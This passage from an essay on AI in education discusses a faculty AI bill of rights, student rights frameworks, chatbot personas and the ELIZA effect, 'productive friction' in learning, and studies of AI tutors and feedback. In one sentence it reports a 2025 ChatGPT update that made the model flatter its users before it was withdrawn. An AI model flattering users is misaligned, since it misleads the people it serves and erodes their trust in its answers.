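James DeVaney, who directs the University of Michigan's Center for Academic Innovation, made a more ambitious case for working with the companies at a summit on AI and learning in March 2026. He argued that decisions made now will shape the future of learning and that universities have the expertise to help define it. In *What the Future of Learning Looks Like in the Era of AI*, Corp quotes him calling partnerships with industry "essential to building what comes next". On this view, universities that stay away leave the companies to design that future without them.

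Conrad could accept much of that. The Blueprint asks institutions to let instructors work with developers and vendors on the tools they adopt. Michigan has its own campus chatbot, U-M GPT, and although it runs on an OpenAI model, it is a step toward the university-designed interfaces she hoped for in 2023. She would probably ask who speaks for the university in these partnerships. Deans, provosts and faculty attended the summit, but many of the speakers came from industry, and OpenAI's presenter worked in sales, or "GTM" (go-to-market).

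Three undergraduates also spoke, saying that they used AI every day and wanted clear rules and courses on using it well. The following month, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Summit Explores Challenges and Opportunities for “Leaders and Best”* (2026), the student body president asked the university to teach essential AI skills and to include students in shaping campus tools. The Blueprint would support the second request only weakly. Under the rights of educators, it mentions student advice on policies for mandatory AI use, but none of the six student rights includes a say in purchasing.

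Conrad's own letter to Michigan, in November 2025, was prompted by a different issue, the data center planned for Ypsilanti. She said when she announced it that she had also sent it to UMGiving, the university's fundraising arm. That choice of recipient suggests she had in mind that alumni, who have no vote on a university's contracts, can stop donating.

The plan is a joint project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter* describes local opposition to it. The university calls it a research computing center, and in The University Record's *A closer look at Los Alamos, U-M research facility* says it will draw about 50 megawatts at first and 100 at most, less than a tenth of what large commercial data centers often use. In July 2026 the University of Michigan (2026) was still comparing two sites and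 said that the facility would not produce nuclear weapons. The residents of Ypsilanti have the same complaint as Transylvania's faculty, that an institution made a large commitment to computing before the people affected had a real say, though their dispute doesn't bear on whether an instructor may require a chatbot.

### Later bills of rights

In *An AI Bill of Rights for Educators*, written for the EngageAI Institute with funding from the National Science Foundation, Amendola, Bass and colleagues (2024) say they "drew inspiration" from both Conrad's Blueprint and the White House's. They list six rights for schoolteachers: support, agency, fairness, equitable access, advocacy and information. Agency is close to Conrad's autonomy, and advocacy includes "resisting AI tools". But their list begins with support for using AI, and it includes equal access to good tools, which Conrad does not include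 among her rights.

Conrad's influence then spread indirectly. Kip Glazer, a California high school principal, worked on the EngageAI document and wanted to share its ideas with students. Glazer (2025) explains in *Learners Light the Way* that this led students at the school to create an "AI Bill of Rights for Students".

No such evidence connects Conrad to the Student AI Bill of Rights, which Student Defense (2026), a legal advocacy group, released in April 2026. The announcement does not mention her, and she is not among the advisers named in Student Defense's *AI is Rapidly Transforming Higher Education*. The overlaps may come from the White House principles, which anyone could have borrowed.

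| Student Defense | Closest right in Conrad | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Transparency and notice | Notice; guidance | Student Defense covers AI that tracks students or makes decisions about their education. Conrad's notice covers only the assessment of assignments. |
| II. Human oversight and appeal | Notice; appeal | Student Defense includes admissions and finances. Conrad wants a human to make the final decision on all coursework, and details how to contest a cheating charge. |
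| III. Data and intellectual property | Privacy and creative control | Student Defense says students own their work and that enrolling is not consent to its commercial use. Conrad lets them opt out of risky assignments. |
| IV. Safe use of AI | None of the six | Student Defense promises an education free from automated bias. Conrad relies on the White House principle against discrimination. |
| V. A share in AI's benefits | None | Student Defense says colleges must prepare students to work with AI. |

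Student Defense covers more of university life than Conrad does, and students may gain more from its protections in admissions and financial aid than from anything in her list. Their real disagreement is over Student Defense's fifth article, which assumes that students will need to work with AI. A college could use that article to press instructors who refuse, although an elective course might satisfy it just as well.

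The announcement calls Student Defense's bill the first of its kind for higher education. Conrad's Blueprint, which also covers universities, is almost three years older, so the claim is true only of bills devoted to college students. The bill is not legally binding either, as Digital Watch's *Student AI rights framework unveiled* notes, and its five articles give instructors no rights of their own. The teaching center behind the University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Student AI Bill of Rights* page asks readers what a faculty version would look like, although Conrad had published one in 2023.

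Younger students want access as well as protection. *The Students First Act* (2026), the Student Senate's model bill for public schools, passed by 84 votes to 14 in July. It would let students refuse unnecessary data collection and guarantee them at least one school-approved AI model to use.

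## Chatbots that seem like persons, and the effort of learning to write

The student senators want schools to offer an approved AI model, but that leaves its form open. The best-known products are chatbots that call themselves "I". Conrad told When Experts Attack! that this is "a deliberate choice", as is the way ChatGPT talks about understanding. She thinks the companies chose this language to produce the ELIZA effect, the tendency to assume that a computer that converses has a mind.

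### Why chatbots say "I"

The effect is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT in the 1960s to imitate a therapist. His secretary once asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. *The Prompt Box is a Minefield* tells the story and quotes Weizenbaum's later judgment that a short time with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

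Weizenbaum didn't expect people to become attached to ELIZA, but they did, which complicates Conrad's charge because it shows that a company can produce the effect without intending it. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, which is full of the word "I". But by 2022 the effect was well known, and companies have a good deal of control over how their products talk. Watkins and Monroe recount that in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and soon withdrew it. That supports Conrad's point that a chatbot's manner is adjustable, though it suggests that companies don't always get the manner they wanted.

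Her evidence about motive is circumstantial. OpenAI hopes to build artificial general intelligence, and a chatbot lets users pretend they are already talking to Data from *Star Trek*. *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2023), a guide for instructors that Critical AI @ Rutgers maintains with the editors of the journal that published Conrad's Blueprint, goes further. It accuses OpenAI of abandoning decades of good practice by releasing a chatbot that speaks in the first person, and says companies now make money from the ELIZA effect. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, warns that companies can tune such systems to seem authoritative as well as friendly. For schoolwork, seeming authoritative is probably the bigger problem, because a student who takes the chatbot for a knowledgeable person has less reason to check its answers.

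The Rutgers guide also says that language models do not understand language as people do. Conrad's claim about design doesn't depend on this. Even if a model understands a student's essay, the company still decided to give it a friendly voice, and the student may still wrongly believe that it likes her or cares whether she passes. If it understands nothing, printing its suggestions in the margin without an "I" would not make them more reliable. The claim that these systems understand nothing has become harder to defend now that AI agents complete projects clients used to pay professionals for, and much depends on what "understand" means. The claim about design is as strong as it was in 2023, except that a model that does understand doesn't mislead anyone by saying so.

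Conrad also said that the companies could have built something other than a chatbot. One can imagine a writing tool that underlines an ambiguous sentence and lists the two ways a reader might take it, with no name or greeting. MagicSchool instead made its assistant a unicorn named Raina.

There is still a good case for conversation. A student who has never heard of a comma splice can't look it up, but she can ask why her teacher circled the comma, and ask again if the answer makes no sense. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the research on AI in education for Stanford University in November 2026, describe a study of American high school students that compared an interactive AI tool with a digital textbook. The students with the AI tool had a better experience and scored higher, both immediately and several days later. But an impersonal program can also answer follow-up questions.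 The study compared an interactive tool with a book, not a chatty tool with an impersonal one, so it is not evidence that students need a character to talk to.

### The paper as an exercise

"I don't want a perfect paper," Conrad said in the same interview. She wants students to learn how to write one, and she said the same about computer code. A teacher assigns a paper because the student has to work out what to claim, find that the evidence doesn't quite support it, and rewrite. Conrad accepted that she needs to reconsider an assignment if a student hands in something ChatGPT generated.

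Critics of AI in education often call this useful effort "friction". Productive friction is effort or delay that helps a person learn or think. Kamperman told the University of Kansas that friction became the key phrase at the institutes, and that it is "probably how you learn to manipulate the text". He also acknowledged a debate about how much friction learning requires.

Conrad and Kamperman use the word "friction" in response to the AI industry's own use of it. They cite Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who presented a new model in 2024 as a way to "reduce friction". They want to restore productive friction, but in that passage they are mainly thinking of people deciding whether to adopt AI, who should slow down and look at the harms. The effort of drafting an essay is a different kind of friction. Evidence that students learn by struggling with a paragraph does not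 show that a school should take longer to choose its software, or the reverse.

Conrad's 2024 blog post "Friction v. 'Magic'" concerns teachers' work. MagicSchool and the nonprofit Khan Academy's Khanmigo can produce lesson plans, discussion prompts and quiz questions in moments, and promoters say such tools save time. Conrad wrote that their "quiet logic" is that "what is being automated is actually what matters". She and Kamperman later explained that automating assessments and teaching aids implies that these are the important part of teaching and that the relationship between teacher and student is secondary. They also doubted that teachers would get to keep the time they saved, because an administrator who believes that the tools help might assign a teacher more courses, including some outside her field.

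Research partly supports Conrad here. According to Walker and colleagues, earlier studies found that AI shortened lesson planning without making the lessons worse. But in a newer study, giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence, and students of lower-performing teachers learned less. Weaker teachers may come to understand a lesson partly by planning it, though one study can't establish that. AI helped more with feedback. Educators who started from AI-generated drafts or suggestions gave students more and better comments without spending more time.

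Jen Roberts, a teacher, uses MagicSchool in a way that could even increase the friction. In Scientific American's *After teaching for 30 years, Jen Roberts has found an unlikely ally*, she says that AI doesn't really save her time but lets her do more with it. Her students get their writing back in days instead of weeks, and she has seen some run a draft through MagicSchool four to six times in one class period. She can't give 36 students that much feedback herself. If they revise after each round, they are doing more of the work that Conrad wants them to do. Roberts believes they are also revising better, but this is her impression and doesn't show how well they write alone.

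One sympathetic reader of Conrad's post thought she conceded too much by using the word "friction", because it implies that education is a journey, on which friction only slows you down. The reader preferred to compare students to athletes, who run in circles and put the weights back on the rack, because the work is done on the athlete. In a reply that is evidently Conrad's, she said that she and others had suggested friction was the point of education, and that she saw education as friction against other systems, such as surveillance capitalism. This doesn't quite answer the objection. The athletic comparison makes her case better than "friction" does, because everyone can see why a machine that lifts the weights for you is no use. She had a better answer when the same reader compared her to King Canute facing the tide. She replied that the comparison, which treats technology as a force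 of nature, was "a bit too technodeterministic" for her taste.

### The summit and the institute

Conrad and Kamperman first tried their ideas on other teachers at the one-day summit in Kansas on 1 June 2023, which 35 educators attended. Participants designed three versions of an assignment on part of Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*. One was as they would have written it before AI, one anticipated students using AI, and one permitted or required it. Many participants had asked beforehand about detecting AI, but the organizers steered them toward redesigning assignments to discourage its use. The organizers also chose demonstrations that showed the tools failing, so the program contributed to any doubts participants took home about them.

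The June 2024 institute lasted a week because an afternoon was too short to rethink even one assignment. Its 23 participants, from 33 applicants, included two librarians and an IT specialist. On the first day they played the role of students for the climate change essay. Despite the invented sources, many participants saw from the exercise how vulnerable traditional writing assignments were to AI.

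The next day they tried Khanmigo and MagicSchool without set tasks. Many saw the use of instant lesson plans and quizzes, and a few found that their schools had already bought licenses. They then asked whether the time saved would go to struggling students or lead to more school budget cuts. Conrad and Kamperman also ask whether students in some classes might benefit more from learning to take better notes than from all the slides and handouts the tools can produce.

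One group noticed the "obsequious politeness" of ChatGPT and other chatbots, and built the lesson in which college students program bots to act as friends or enemies. Most of the grade comes from a presentation in which students argue a case about language models, using their transcripts as evidence. Of the institute's lessons, this one best fits Conrad's argument about design. Students who have set a bot's personality themselves will find it hard to keep thinking that nobody designed it. The lesson also asks them to build their own argument, although a chatbot could draft the presentation.

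Conrad and Kamperman's essay is an account of practice, with no comparison group. The enthusiastic survey responses came from the educators who attended, not from their students. The essay shows what teachers can make in a week if they have time and expert help, but other research would have to test whether anyone writes better as a result.

### What experiments have found

In their Stanford review, Walker and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which met their standard for showing cause and effect. They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces the work for them, but that neither use helps consistently.

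The finding closest to Conrad's concern comes from a 2026 study by Contractor and Reyes. American college students who used AI mainly to draft essays wrote better ones while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote an essay without it. As Conrad would expect, using AI to produce better essays had not made them better writers. But they did not fall behind either, which is a milder result than many critics of AI would predict. This part of the study was exploratory and doesn't establish that drafting with AI made the difference, because students who chose to use it that way may have differed from the others to begin with.

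In the same study, students who used a chatbot to learn unfamiliar material did better on tests they took without AI. Two 2025 studies, by Bastani and colleagues on Turkish high school students and by Kosmyna and colleagues on American undergraduates, had found that students who used general-purpose AI did worse once they had to work without it. Walker and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because students used the chatbots for different purposes, although the tools, tasks and students also differed.

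An analysis of an online mathematics platform shows that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on practice problems that they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. On supervised tests, they did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. They had probably skipped some of the practice that would have taught them, which can happen without anyone assigning a chatbot. Watkins and Monroe cite Anthropic's 2025 report on about a million anonymized student chats with its model Claude, in which students sought direct answers or shortcuts in nearly half of the top chats.

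AI feedback looks more promising than AI drafting, because it leaves the writing to the student. In studies comparing AI feedback with educators' feedback, students learned about as much from either, and found the AI feedback clearer and more motivating. But feedback also teaches students what an essay should be. Kirkwood Adams and Maria Baker, who teach writing at Columbia University, used three increasingly developed prompts to get ChatGPT's feedback on 50 published student essays. The essays already met the goals of their first-year course, which treats the essay as a form of inquiry. ChatGPT described the essays favorably, but its suggested revisions reflected a narrower idea of the genre, and better prompts did little to change that. Adams and Baker qualified their findings after two brief follow-up tests. Their study did not measure learning, since no student revised in response to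 the feedback, and newer models may do better. Still, a student who follows such advice may write a tidier but less inquiring essay, which a trial measuring scores could miss.

A tool meant for learning can also do harm. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a randomized trial of an AI tutor built into courses at a large American public university, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, roughly a drop from the middle of the class to the 36th percentile. Participation in the course's online system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. If students had only moved their studying to the tutor, their grades should have held up. The researchers suspect that the tutor displaced learning activities that were already working.

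Buying a product designed for education therefore doesn't guarantee better results. In March 2026, in the previous edition of the Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) saw more promise in tutors that reason step by step instead of giving answers than in general-purpose tools. By November, the reviewers had found that educational tools did not always outperform ordinary chatbots. Results also vary by setting. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts an AI assistant that hurt college students' grades with a study suggesting that a little AI-powered math practice might help struggling middle schoolers.

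The most encouraging summary comes from the economist David Deming, a former pessimist about AI in the classroom. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) reviewed 75 studies and counted 49 with broadly positive results, 16 with mixed or null results, and 10 with negative results. To check whether researchers had been hiding bad results, he looked at the 14 studies he could confirm had published their plans in advance. Nine of those were positive, almost the same proportion. That is reassuring, but 14 is a small number, and the tally gives a brief experiment the same weight as a semester-long trial. Another reason for caution about positive summaries in this field is an audit, reported by Barshay (2026) in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, that found serious flaws in research syntheses that had all reached favorable conclusions.

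Despite his optimism, Deming thinks it is bad for students to let AI think and write for them, because it creates an illusion of mastery. He thinks AI can be an excellent tutor and critic for someone who has done their own thinking first. He describes a course at Brown University that supposedly banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor then held the final exam in a supervised room. Many students dropped the course, and the average fell to 49%. The two exams were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much anyone cheated. But a professor who had seen only the midterm would have thought the class had mastered the subject, and a teacher who grades only finished papers can make the same mistake.

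There is still little direct evidence about writing. Most of the newer studies that measured academic results looked at science and computer science, and in the Stanford review's findings on retention, the longest follow-ups came after about a week. Conrad's view fits the findings so far, but learning to write takes years, and nobody has yet followed students long enough to test her view properly.

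### Friction that only excludes

Some difficulties keep people out without teaching them anything. A student with dyslexia who spends an evening correcting her spelling is not learning to argue. A student writing in his second language may know exactly what he thinks about a novel and lose marks over "a" and "the". Teachers who defend friction in general end up defending these burdens too.

*Friction by Design*, a webinar from the education research organization WestEd, separates friction that helps learning from friction that obstructs it, with accessible teaching in mind. In *Productive and Parasitic Friction*, Brake calls the useless kind "parasitic" and complains that most tools remove both kinds indiscriminately. Jon Ippolito is more skeptical of the whole idea. In *Friction and Education*, a discussion published by Ippolito, Vee and colleagues (2026), he argues that writing has always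 been a way of offloading mental work. A shopping list, for example, saves its author the effort of remembering, which few teachers would consider a loss.

Conrad's practice is more flexible than the slogan that friction is the point. The 2024 institute included a talk on AI and accessibility by her Kansas colleague James Basham. One group of teachers designed a lesson that uses AI to paraphrase Shakespeare in different dialects, making the language easier so that students can engage with the play. These examples suggest a workable rule, although Conrad and Kamperman don't state it, that students should do the work the course exists to teach and can get help with the rest. For example, a history teacher can let a student with dyslexia use software to fix her spelling, because the course isn't meant to teach spelling.

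The rule is hardest to apply to a second-language writer in a writing course, because finding the right sentence is what he struggles with and also what the course is meant to teach. A chatbot that rewrites his paragraph removes the difficulty along with the chance to learn. If it points out the problem and explains it instead, he still has to fix the sentence himself. That leaves him with more work than his classmates, and a teacher who cares about fairness might reasonably give him extra time or mark the grammar less heavily.

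AI makes work easier for disadvantaged students, but that does not necessarily mean it helps them. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence on whether AI narrows or widens educational inequality. In the university trial that Bartanen discusses, the estimated losses were greater among students who were the first in their families to attend college.
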